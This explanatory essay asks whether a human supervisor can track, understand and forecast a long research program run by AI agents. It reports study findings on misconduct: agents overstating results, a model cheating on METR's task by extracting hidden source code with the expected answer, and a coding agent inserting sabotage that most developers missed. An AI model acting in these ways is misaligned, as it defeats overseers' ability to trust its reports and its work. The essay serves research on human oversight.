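False alarms matter more than you might expect from the 74%, because in practice far fewer than half of projects might have a given flaw. If one in ten did, an auditor with the logs and code would flag about 35 projects in 100, but only eight of them would have the flaw. With the paper alone, it would flag about 45, and five would have it. The logs and code help a lot, but someone still has to sort the real problems from the false alarms.

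The auditor was a 2025 model, so a current one would probably do better. The researchers also planted some of the flaws by hand, and those may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The study provides no direct evidence about human reviewers, but a supervisor with under two minutes per result has no time to read the logs and might well delegate that to a model.

### Flaws in plain sight

Agents can also mislead even when they disclose everything. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each. The papers' authors graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission, giving one study 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

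The researchers went through the agents' code and found no sign of hidden or misrepresented experiments. If anything, the agents were too quick to give up their more marketable claims and report negative results.

One question was how to detect when a model for analyzing tables is given data unlike its training data. The agent tried six statistics based on the model's internal workings, found that none helped, and concluded that no signal of that kind would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". The six failures were in the paper, but they didn't support the conclusion.

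An AI reviewer that the agent consulted had raised the same objection, but in a list with many minor ones, and the agent gave them all similar weight. Over many rounds of review, the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The other study ended up so hedged that David Africa, who graded it, found it hard to tell what the agent had done. A supervisor could get a similar weekly report that mentions every weakness but doesn't show which one invalidates the result.

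The same study shows why a supervisor needs to know how a program came to change direction. The agent set aside about 42 hours to explore three methods. It tried the first, saw some positive results and settled on it after five hours, without testing the other two. A reader of the finished paper would learn which method the agent used and could easily assume it had outperformed the other two.

This evidence comes from two questions. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with a different model and different software, nearly all the same failures recurred.

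The research group Epoch AI found a simpler problem, that agents overstated what they had achieved. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Epoch could tell that the agents' write-ups were overstated because it had the human result to compare them with. A supervisor usually has no such result, because the program exists to find something new.

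### People checking agents' work

Supervisors could catch some of these problems by checking the work themselves. So far, the studies of people doing this are fairly discouraging.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. Twelve of them worked at the same company as the researchers, so other workplaces may differ. The researchers found developers taking passed tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct, partly because the code itself was hard to review. But a test catches only the mistakes its author thought of. A research supervisor who treated a good score as proof that an experiment was sound would be doing the same thing.

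*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that inserted sabotage, and 94% didn't detect it. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. Most of the failures occurred because developers barely reviewed the code.

The most detailed work on checking is *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026). In three studies of 12 people each, employees of a large tech firm checked the work of an agent that browses the web.

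In the first study, people used the agent's ordinary display, a long list of steps with summaries in between. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. Most often, in six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six people noticed.

The second study compared three ways of condensing the steps. With a flowchart of what the agent had done, people recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. With a *specification*, which lists what a right answer must satisfy and what the agent assumed, they recognized 65%, though they took longer. The tasks differed between designs, which may explain part of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart can show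 a sensible plan without showing whether the agent carried it out properly.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the specification and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new people each checked eight answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
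| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the new display made people faster at catching errors but no better at it. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected when using the old display. This count is derived from the percentages and averages in the paper. People who accepted wrong answers also became more confident that they were right.

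Only 12 people took part, so the size of that rise in confidence is very uncertain, but the researchers offer a plausible reason for it. The new display put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as met, even when the agent was wrong.

A supervisor has a harder job than these people did. Their tasks took about four minutes to check, had one accepted answer and were simple enough that many people redid them in a browser, but a supervisor can't redo a week of experiments in an afternoon.

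### What dashboards show and hide

Even so, a better display does seem to help with perception. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn et al., 2026) tested one on records of agents doing machine-learning research, the closest match to the supervisor's weekly reading. Eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, how long each part took and which files it had produced. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with an existing dashboard. They also got 93% right instead of 80%, although one person's score of 50% on the existing dashboard accounts for some of the difference in accuracy.

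The questions were about facts, so the study doesn't show whether people understood the research any better. At 90 seconds per fact, the supervisor of the invented program, who has 1 minute 43 seconds for each result, could look up only one fact about each experiment.

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to help developers run several coding agents at once. It shows each agent's progress and which agents need an answer. In a test with 16 developers, people completed work 63% faster and said keeping track took less effort. But they didn't feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. Long and colleagues conclude that people need an easy way to get from the overview to the evidence behind it. They also mention a six-week deployment of three research agents, the same length as the invented program, in which the complaint was "overwhelming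 information".

Other tools have been deployed or proposed without a controlled test. In *Project Progress Desk*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a dashboard that about 30 people in their lab use every day. Each project has a weighted checklist and a progress bar. When an agent finishes a task, it files a "receipt" with its result and the supporting files. The software checks that the task is on the checklist and that the files haven't changed, then moves the bar. For example, if baseline runs make up 30% of a project and an agent goes from 17 to 23 of the 30 planned runs, the bar moves up six points.

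The bar shows how much work is finished, not how well it went. In week three, an item such as "test 31 variants of method C" would reach 100% whether one variant had worked or all of them. The same tool also keeps a history of the approaches that agents have tried, including the ones that failed, and the lab used it to choose between two versions of a hardware design. This history would help more than the bar, because it would have shown the supervisor the 30 failures, as long as the agents had filed receipts for them. Ye and colleagues plan to compare the dashboard with an ordinary table of projects but haven't yet done so.

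*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes a display that shows whether agents have met each goal and hides the individual steps unless the user opens them. There is no user study yet. Zhou's example is planning a trip, where hiding the steps makes sense because a good flight is no worse if the agent looked at 30 bad ones first. In research, the number of failed attempts changes what a success means. If the goal were "find a faster variant" and an agent succeeded after 30 failures, the display would mark the goal as met and hide the failures by default.

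The records often exist already, because agents need them. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improved on the published methods of 105 AI papers, taking about five hours for each. The system keeps a file of every idea the agents have considered, what they tried and how it turned out, so that they don't lose track between steps. It also has rules against invalid gains, such as improving a score by changing how the test works. A supervisor could read the same file. The file would be long, but a weekly report could easily fit a count of failed attempts beside each success.

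### Deciding what counts as a fact

The jobs of pilots and controllers change little from month to month, which is why Endsley and Rodgers could list the facts a controller needs. In a research program, someone has to decide which facts are relevant, and the next result may change that decision.

Even a simple count can depend on such a decision. In June, METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR found that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. A run in which the model cheated could count as a success, as a failure or as no result at all. Counting successful runs seems to require only perception, but here it also required deciding what success meant.

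The decision about which facts matter can also come very early. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers, and the kind of research it produced shifted with the one or two sentences that set the research area. A supervisor who quickly wrote a similar instruction on day one may have decided, without noticing, which facts would matter in week three.

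People also change their minds as they see results. Some participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues revised what they wanted once the agent showed them the options, and one settled for five recipes out of six. Such changes make it harder to score an agent working on a shopping list, but in research they are often progress, because learning what to look for is part of the work.

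Part of the list stays the same whatever the topic. A supervisor will want to know how many experiments the agents ran, how many failed, which ones they dropped, and which data and baselines they used. A fixed template could require all of this every week, and it would have exposed the gap in week three. But it can't include facts that only become relevant later.

If the agents decide what else to report, the supervisor sees only what the agents consider relevant, and they may have left out the 30 failures because failures seemed uninteresting. A supervisor who makes that decision instead has to understand the program well enough to know what to ask for. A complete log solves some of this problem, because the supervisor can go back to it with a new question, but it only helps with questions about things the agents recorded and varied.

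Suppose that in week four an agent discovers that method C's advantage disappears when the training examples come in a different order. Every earlier experiment had used the same order, and nobody had thought it worth mentioning. That shared order is now the most important fact about all 840 results from the first three weeks. Repeating them all with the examples in a new order would take 21 days, which is all the time the program had left at the end of week three. Repeating only the 20 that the program's conclusions depend on would take half a day, but the supervisor would have to know which 20 those are.

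## Can anyone project where a research program is heading?

In the invented program, the agents discover in week four that method C's advantage depends on the order of the training examples. A supervisor who had perceived and understood everything through week three would probably not have predicted this. Projection (Level 3) can mean three things in a research program.

The supervisor may want to know the *next state of running work* (how a training run already under way will end), the *result of a given experiment* (whether an experiment the agents have planned will succeed), or the *direction of the program* (which ideas the agents will be pursuing in three weeks).

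Among research forecasts, only predicting the next state of work already running closely resembles projecting an aircraft's path. An aircraft mostly continues along its course, and a training run continues under fixed settings, so a forecaster can extend what has happened so far. Predicting an experiment's result is more like predicting how well a new type of aircraft will fly. Predicting the program's direction requires predicting what researchers will decide after seeing results that don't exist yet.

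### How a training run will end

A language model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, usually drops fast during training and then levels off. Researchers watch the start of this curve and stop the runs that look hopeless. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether AI models can also judge a run from the start of its curve. They gave 11 language models the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs, along with the settings, a description and some of the code, and asked them to predict the rest. They compared the models with programs that extend a curve without any information about the experiment.

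A forecaster scored 0 for doing no better than repeating the last observed value, and 1 for a perfect forecast. For example, if repeating the last value gives an average error of 0.10, a forecaster with an average error of 0.04 scores 0.6.

| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting program |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth loss curves | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Noisy reward curves, from models that learn by trial and error | 0.43 | 0.13 |
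| Public runs with sparse records | 0.31 | 0.07 |

A forecaster can project a smooth curve mostly from its shape, so knowing about the experiment hardly helps. Knowing how similar runs had turned out helped much more. When Zhao and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Sol the three most similar past runs, its error on loss curves fell by 39%. Outage managers similarly compare this year's outage with earlier ones.

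Sudden failures were much harder to foresee. When allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general monitor caught 41% of failures in advance. A simple threshold did better, but it used the same measurement that had defined many of the failures. If 20 of the invented program's 280 weekly experiments were going to fail, a monitor like this would catch about eight of them and stop about 52 healthy ones.

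An agent's overall progress is also hard to forecast. Zhao and colleagues studied the best score a research agent had reached so far, which typically stays flat for a long time and then jumps. For a single agent, no forecaster did better than assuming the score would stay where it was. But when the forecasting models were given several agents' attempts at each task, they could rank the tasks by how much improvement was still to come. Their rankings correlated at about 0.7 with the real order, compared with 0.54 for the best simpler method. So a supervisor with several agents on each line of research might learn which line has the most improvement left without knowing what any one agent will achieve next.

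These forecasts also cover hours, not weeks. If each experiment in the invented program takes six hours, a forecast made a fifth of the way through covers the remaining 4.8 hours. The supervisor won't be there to use it, but the agents could use it to stop bad runs early. In a replay of ten groups of pretraining runs, GPT-5.6 Sol picked one run per group to continue, which saved about two-thirds of the training. The chosen runs' final results were very close to the best in each group.

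### Whether an experiment will work

People can forecast the results of some experiments well, at least as a group. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics how hard online workers would work at pressing two keys under 15 incentives, such as a donation to charity. The academics already knew how the workers had performed under three simple pay schemes. The average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than the forecasts of 96% of the individual academics. Academics with more citations did no better than the others. The invented program has only one supervisor, so there are no other forecasts to average with theirs.

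Supervisors often have to judge whether a result will hold up on a second run, and forecasts of replications are closer to that question. In 2015 Anna Dreber and colleagues had researchers bet on whether 41 published psychology findings would replicate. The market prices predicted the right outcome 71% of the time. But only 16 of the 41 replicated, so someone who bet against every finding would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers' answers to a survey before the betting were right only 58% of the time. A 2021 analysis of 103 findings from four such projects put the markets' accuracy at 73%.

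Experts did worse with AI research. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five specialists in language AI, from a group of 25, judged each of 45 difficult pairs. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers. It was right on 64.4% of the same 45 pairs.

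The model got 29 pairs right and the experts got 22. Random guessing would get at least 29 right about 4% of the time. The model's 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs is much stronger evidence that it had learned something, but no experts judged the full set. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair and judged other people's ideas, whereas a supervisor would have weeks of earlier results from the same program.

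Language models beat human experts at predicting the results of neuroscience studies, according to *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models trained on past comparisons of AI ideas forecast research success at least as well as frontier models did.

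A supervisor can choose the better of two ideas without knowing how much better it is. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five current models to predict the score after each of 269 changes to a machine-learning program. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether the score would improve or get worse, but its forecasts accounted for only about half of the variation in the results. All five models underestimated large effects. Accuracy also varied widely by task, with Opus 5.5's forecasts accounting for 94% of the variation in results for classifying toxic comments and 39% for identifying dog breeds. A supervisor wouldn't know in advance which of these tasks their own program resembled.

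*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports the test most like a research program. People and AI models worked on open-ended problems by choosing one experiment after another. Other models then predicted 1,173 of the results from the task, the plan and the scores so far. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the errors relative to how much the score usually moved from one experiment to the next. Predicting that the next score would equal the last one gave an error of 0.608, and predicting that it would equal the best score so far gave 0.561.

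They also repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new random numbers. The results varied enough that even someone who knew the true average would have an error of at least 0.211. Models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and that minimum, which puts their error near 0.41. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap by late 2030. No humans made forecasts, so we don't know how a supervisor's forecasts would compare.

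An agent may not predict the results of its own experiments better than its supervisor can. In *rTaste* (2026), six models read a paper, designed small follow-up experiments and predicted whether each would pass a threshold. Their own reading and searching didn't measurably improve their forecasts. The same model did about as well when it saw only the paper and the written plans, which a supervisor could also read, but each condition ran only once.

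Good experiments should also be hard to predict. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a researcher who already knows how an experiment will turn out can skip it and save the computing power. So as agents get better at choosing experiments, the ones they run may become harder to forecast. Surprises are nearly always bad news for an air traffic controller, but a research supervisor who is never surprised may be wasting computing power on unnecessary experiments.

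### What a field will study next

Predicting direction is harder still, and most of the evidence is about whole fields. In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how 202 topics' shares of AI papers would change from one year to the next. The best method used the standing of each topic's authors and accounted for 17% of the variation. Extending each topic's past trend in a straight line did nearly as well, at 15%. All the methods were simple, so better ones may be possible.

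They also gave models the main papers that a future paper would build on and asked them to predict its title and abstract. GPT-5 scored 5.64 out of 10 for similarity to the real paper, while submitting one of the source papers at random would have scored 4.31. So GPT-5 only partly predicted the new paper, even when given the main work behind it.

Vague forecasts are easier to get right. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models read the recent papers on a topic and propose five ideas that researchers would publish over the next few months. Given a summary of the recent papers, GPT-4.1 proposed at least one idea that matched a later paper 76% of the time. Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model, reached 95%, but its ideas were broader. Across the models they compared for breadth, the broadest ideas matched a later paper about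 twice as often as the most specific ones (41% against 21%). Similarly, a supervisor who predicts that "the agents will keep improving method C" may be right every week without learning anything.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They turned 4,760 scientific advances into questions about whether each advance would happen, how and when. GPT-5.4 picked the right approach from four options 79% of the time. But it was right only 49% of the time about whether an advance would happen, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. Its predicted dates were nine and a half months too late on average. Newer models may do better, but picking a plausible approach from a list still seems much easier than knowing whether and when anyone will use it.

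### Which way the agents will turn

A program run by a few agents could be more predictable than a research field, because the agents' habits and rules limit what they do. Nobody seems to have tested how well people can forecast where such a program is going. But several studies have recorded when agents change direction, and these records show how well some simple forecasts would have done.

*TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people and agents working on the same seven machine-learning competitions. An edit counted as a change of direction if it altered the type of model, the data representation, the training objective or the way of checking results. People changed direction in 25% of their edits, OpenAI's Codex in 9%, and MLEvolve, which develops several versions of a solution at once, in 58%.

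Someone who always predicted that the next edit would not change direction would be right 91% of the time with Codex and 42% of the time with MLEvolve. If each edit were independent, Codex would have a 39% chance of making ten edits in a row without changing direction, and MLEvolve would almost never do so. Both systems used the same model, so the difference comes from the software around it. A supervisor who had learned what to expect from one system could badly misjudge the other.

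Some systems have written rules that partly determine their direction. In *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a language model chooses after each round of experiments whether to start a new line of research, extend the best solution, refine it or stop. Until something beats the baseline, the rules require each round to start from the baseline. In the last 30% of rounds, they allow only refining or stopping.

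In one run, the system had ten rounds to improve a program that forecasts time series. It first tried three well-known designs, and all of them failed. In round 4 it looked at how the different measurements in the data affect each other, and this worked. It extended that solution for three rounds, refined it in round 8 and stopped in round 9. Anyone who had read the rules could have predicted that the system would try a new approach after each early failure, and could have narrowed the last two decisions to two options each. But they couldn't have predicted the idea in round 4 from the rules.

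Agents may also be predictable because they get stuck. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that automated research tends to settle into small refinements of the current best solution unless someone gives it outside direction. Kirgis and colleagues similarly found that their agents struggled to find a new approach after the evidence refuted their first hypotheses. A forecast that such agents will continue on their current path may be fairly accurate, and it would also be a reason to intervene.

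A controller can usually say where an airliner will be in two hours because the pilot has filed a flight plan. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, required similar plans in Station, a simulated research community of six agents. A run lasts 300 *ticks*, and each agent takes one turn per tick. Agents choose their own directions, but each has to submit a proposal and promise to pursue it for at least 60 ticks. One agent, the Supervisor, rejects nearly all requests to switch early and may not suggest directions itself. Every 50 ticks, each agent also has to review its own work as an outside expert would.

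Du and Chung gave Station the research questions from three conference papers and withheld the answers. On average, it rediscovered 62.7% of the papers' findings. A team of Codex agents found 15.4%, and versions of The AI Scientist v2 found 14.4% to 20.6%. On one of the three questions, Station's score dropped from 75.8% to 57.9% without the commitments and self-reviews, and the average project length fell from 67 ticks to 55.5. These figures come from three runs of each version. Du and Chung removed both features together, so we can't tell which one mattered more.

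No one was asked to forecast Station's direction, but its proposals would make that easier. Anyone who reads an approved proposal knows roughly what that agent will be doing for the next 60 ticks, a fifth of the run. In the invented program, that would be a little over eight days, slightly longer than the review interval. The drawback is that an agent with a bad idea has to stick with it for that long. Even without the commitment, projects lasted almost as long as the rule requires, so "the same as last time" would often have been a good forecast.

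The results also suggest that a supervisor who assumed agents would find what human researchers found would have been right for about five findings in eight with Station, and about one in six with the other systems. An author of one of the three papers rated 24 agent proposals that fell outside the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them 1 or 2 points out of 5 because they focused on minor details. So a supervisor who predicts the agents' next steps by asking "What would I do?" may often be wrong, partly because people and agents expect different futures or weigh their goals differently (low *projection congruence*).

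### Popper's objection

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a reason to think that no forecaster could ever project a research program's direction well. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge affects the course of history and that nobody can predict scientifically how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. Alasdair MacIntyre explains the argument with the example of someone in the Stone Age who predicts that people will invent the wheel. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the forecaster has to describe the rim, the spokes and the axle, and invents the wheel by doing so.

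This applies even more directly to a research program than to history, because the program exists to produce new knowledge. To predict in week three exactly what the agents would learn in week four, the supervisor would have had to think of the order of the training examples, and could then have tested it right away.

But people can describe a result before they establish it. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 and had convincing evidence for it only in 2012. A supervisor can likewise think it 80% likely that method C will fail on a larger model before finding out whether it does. Popper's argument is strongest for ideas that nobody has had yet, and current agents may not produce many of those. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the AI researchers' final entries by novelty, and it found none with a component missing from the existing literature. It found none among the human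 experts' entries either.

If agents mostly tune and combine known techniques, someone could in principle list what they might try. The list would be very long, since there are 19,600 ways to choose just three techniques out of 50. A familiar combination can also produce a new finding. In one Station run, the agents found that retraining only the early layers could restore a hidden transfer of traits between models, a finding Du and Chung believe was new.

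The better reply to Popper is that a supervisor doesn't need to predict discoveries in detail. Popper accepted that people can predict what will happen if certain conditions hold, and many of a supervisor's decisions depend only on such predictions.

The supervisor can list what the agents are likely to do next. If method C works again on a second run, they will probably try it on a larger model. If it fails, they will probably go back to method A. The supervisor can decide in advance what to do in each case without knowing why method C succeeds or fails. The results of Wu and colleagues suggest that choosing from such a list is the easier part of forecasting, but their lists always included the right answer, and a supervisor's list might not.

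The supervisor can also write down *warning signs*, such as a week when nobody repeated an important result or when 90% of the experiments tested the same method. These signs can reveal a problem before anyone knows what it is. Weak evidence suggests that this habit helps researchers too. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often predicted the results in numbers and listed conditions for stopping early. It then needed less computing power to reach the same scores, but the difference could have been due to chance, and the extra thinking may have helped in other ways.

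Finally, the supervisor can know the limits of what could happen. The agents can finish only about 280 experiments before the next review. If they don't have permission to delete old data or exceed the budget, the supervisor doesn't have to predict whether they would try to.

### Six branch points

We can calculate how much it matters that nobody can predict the whole path. Suppose the invented program reaches one branch point a week, where the agents may continue with their current idea, switch to another or combine two. Suppose also that the supervisor predicts each turn correctly with a probability of 0.7, and that the six predictions are independent. The chance of getting the whole path right is then

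0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12

A supervisor who has a 70% chance of being right about each of six branch points has only a 12% chance of being right about all six. With three options at each branch point, there are 729 possible paths, and anyone who predicts just one on day 1 will probably be wrong.

Preparing for more than one option improves the supervisor's odds. If the two most likely options have a combined probability of 90% at each of the six branch points, a supervisor who prepares for both has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of being ready for every turn the program takes.

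A projection also improves if different paths lead to the same place. The agents might abandon method C in week two and return to it in week four, or learn the same thing from another method. Suppose a program on the predicted path has a 70% chance of staying on it each week, and a program that has left has a 50% chance of rejoining. The chance of being on the path is 70% after one week, 64% after two (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), and about 63% after six. The supervisor may well be right about where the program ends up after being wrong about how it gets there. If the chance of rejoining is only 20% a week, the chance of being on the path after six weeks is 41%.

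It is unclear how often real programs return to a path they left. Yan and colleagues found that the best human competitors went back to an earlier approach in 9% of the versions where they could have done so. Codex did it once in all its runs, and MLEvolve never did. The paths of agents like these would have to converge in some other way. For example, agents with different starting points might all end up refining the same popular method.

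The predictions are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the supervisor understands the program well and predicts 90% of turns correctly, and a 50% chance that they misunderstand it and predict only 50%. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but the chance of getting all six right rises to 27%. The chance of getting all six wrong also rises, from 0.07% to about 0.8%. A supervisor with a wrong mental model may keep making the same mistake, so several wrong predictions in a row are a reason to question the model.

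### One week at a time

Weekly reviews help more than any of this, because at each one the supervisor learns which way the program went and then has to predict only the next turn, rather than all six on day 1. They still have a 70% chance of being right each time, but an early mistake no longer spoils the later predictions. On average they get 4.2 of the six right, and they have a 74% chance of getting at least four.

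| Task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Predict all six turns on day 1 | 12% |
| Prepare for the two likeliest options at every turn | 53% |
| Predict where the program will be after six weeks, if half of stray programs rejoin the path each week | 63% |
| Predict one turn at a time, and get at least four of six right | 74% |

Even a one-week forecast covers several decisions, because the agents choose new experiments every day. If the supervisor could predict with 95% accuracy whether the agents would stay on course each day, the forecast for the whole week would be right about 70% of the time (0.95⁷). So the 70% in this example depends on the agents being quite predictable from day to day, and on the supervisor knowing where the program stands at each review. If the report leaves out 30 failed variants, as in week three, the supervisor bases the next forecast on a wrong idea of where the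 program stands.

Forecasting one week ahead may be enough because the supervisor can change the plan at the next weekly review. If the agents change direction unexpectedly just after a review, they will run at most a week of experiments before the supervisor finds out, and some of those may be useful anyway because the agents may have had a good reason for the change. By contrast, an air traffic controller who loses track of two aircraft for a few minutes may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

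Some decisions need a longer forecast. A fair comparison of two approaches could take the agents 15 days, so the supervisor has to judge whether the question will still matter by then. An irreversible action, such as releasing a model, needs a forecast of everything that might follow from it. The supervisor may also have to reserve computers three weeks ahead, when the chance of correctly predicting all three turns is only 34%. For that decision, they need to know roughly how much computing power the agents' work will take, but not which method the agents will be testing.

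## Can awareness of a slow program be measured?

A supervisor can be wrong about where a program stands without realizing it, and good results won't necessarily expose the mistake, so someone would have to test what the supervisor knows. Human factors researchers have many tests of situation awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies and counted 38 measures.

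Some measures of situation awareness rely on observers' ratings of behavior, or on eye movements and heart rate. These would show little about someone who reads reports alone, since an eye tracker can show that a supervisor looked at a table but not how they interpreted it. The better candidates are self-ratings, questions that people answer while they work, and freeze probes.

### Three ways to ask

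The standard freeze probe is Endsley's *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique*, or SAGAT. Researchers list what a person needs to know to do the job and turn the list into questions on all three levels. They freeze the simulation at random moments, three to six minutes apart, and blank the screens while the person answers 10 to 15 of the questions. They then compare the answers with the true state of the simulation.

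Moens and colleagues also recommend keeping each freeze under two minutes and scoring the three levels separately. Researchers often don't follow these recommendations. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness in a flight simulator*, people answered 38 questions on paper during six freezes of up to five minutes, turning to the right so that they couldn't see the flight displays. The freezes came at fixed points, and the researchers added up all the correct answers to get a single score.

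The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) measures awareness while the work continues and the displays stay on. Durso and colleagues developed it for air traffic control in 1998. A researcher phones the controller, and the time the controller takes to pick up shows how busy they are. The researcher then asks, for example, which of two aircraft is higher, and times the answer. A controller who already knows, or knows where to look, will answer faster than one who has to search.

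In a self-rating, people judge their own awareness after the task. The most popular version is the *Situation Awareness Rating Technique*, or SART. People rate ten things from 1 to 7, such as how complex the situation was and how hard they concentrated, and the ratings combine like this:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how much attention the situation required, and supply is how much the person had available. Someone with 14 for understanding, 14 for demand and 20 for supply scores 20. None of the ten ratings has a right answer, so someone who was wrong about everything that happened could still score 20.

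### How good are the measures?

In a 2021 meta-analysis that Moens and colleagues summarize, Endsley collected experiments in which awareness should have differed between conditions, such as two displays, and counted how often each measure detected the difference. SAGAT detected it 85.5% of the time across 152 studies, and 94% of the time in the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended. SPAM detected it 64% of the time. The freeze probe that Hogg's team adapted for control rooms, the closest of these measures to slow work, detected it 75% of the time, but in only four studies.

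SPAM also hurt performance or raised workload in six of 15 studies, while none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT found such an effect.

All the evidence for SAGAT's validity in the 14 reviews comes from two meta-analyses by Endsley, who invented SAGAT. Many different teams ran the underlying experiments, which makes this less worrying, but the way she combined their results has drawn serious criticism.

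*Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) examines how Endsley calculated whether awareness predicts performance. Endsley gave a paper the maximum score if at least one of its correlations was statistically significant, and she averaged only the significant or nearly significant ones. When Bakdash and colleagues included the rest, for a total of 241 correlations from 38 papers, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

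The full marks were also easy to get. A typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, each reported correlation has a 41% chance of being significant. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is about 79% (1 − 0.59³).

If an organization used an awareness test to choose between two supervisors, the one with the higher score would perform better about 65% of the time with a correlation of 0.46, and 59% of the time with 0.29. Both percentages assume that scores and performance follow a bell curve. In a separate meta-analysis, *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance*, Bakdash and colleagues put the plausible range for a single correlation between −0.15 and 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies, is a little more favorable, reporting a moderate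 association.

Because freeze-probe scores correlate only weakly with performance, a quiz is a poor way to predict who will run a program well. The weak correlation doesn't prove that freeze probes measure awareness badly, since people can understand a situation and still fail.

Self-ratings have a worse problem, since they mostly fail to match what people know. Endsley thinks they reflect how confident and how busy people felt. In one study that asked people for answers and for their confidence in those answers, SART scores rose with confidence and fell as accuracy rose. People may also rate their awareness more highly after a success, whatever they knew at the time. A supervisor who has just read about a record result could easily give a higher rating for the same reason.

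### Twenty students and a simulated battle

The study that best supports freeze probes over the alternatives used a planning task, which is closer to a supervisor's work than flying is. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, had 20 students at Brunel University play a military commander whose battlefield was their own campus. Simulated agents sent in reports, which each student used to mark a map with tall buildings, routes, sensitive and hostile areas, and events such as a sniper, a bomb or a fire. The researchers compared each map with an expert's, which had 25 markers. The students got 85.4% right on average.

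During the task, the researchers froze the screens at random and asked questions worth 24 points in total. Afterward, the students filled in SART and answered interview questions about their decisions, such as which piece of information mattered most. The researchers scored the interviews by comparing the facts each student mentioned with an expert's list.

| Measure | Correlation with map accuracy |
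|---|---|
| Freeze probes, all questions | 0.66 |
| Freeze probes, comprehension (Level 2) | 0.69 |
| Freeze probes, perception (Level 1) | Not significant |
| Freeze probes, projection (Level 3) | Not significant |
| SART | Not significant |
| Interview | Not significant |

The three methods didn't correlate significantly with each other either, so they were probably measuring different things.

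With 20 people, the true correlation behind the 0.66 could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.85. The test also overlapped with the task, because some of the freeze questions were about the locations of buildings and fires, which the students had to put on a map. A supervisor's performance depends on decisions, so its correlation with awareness scores would probably be weaker.

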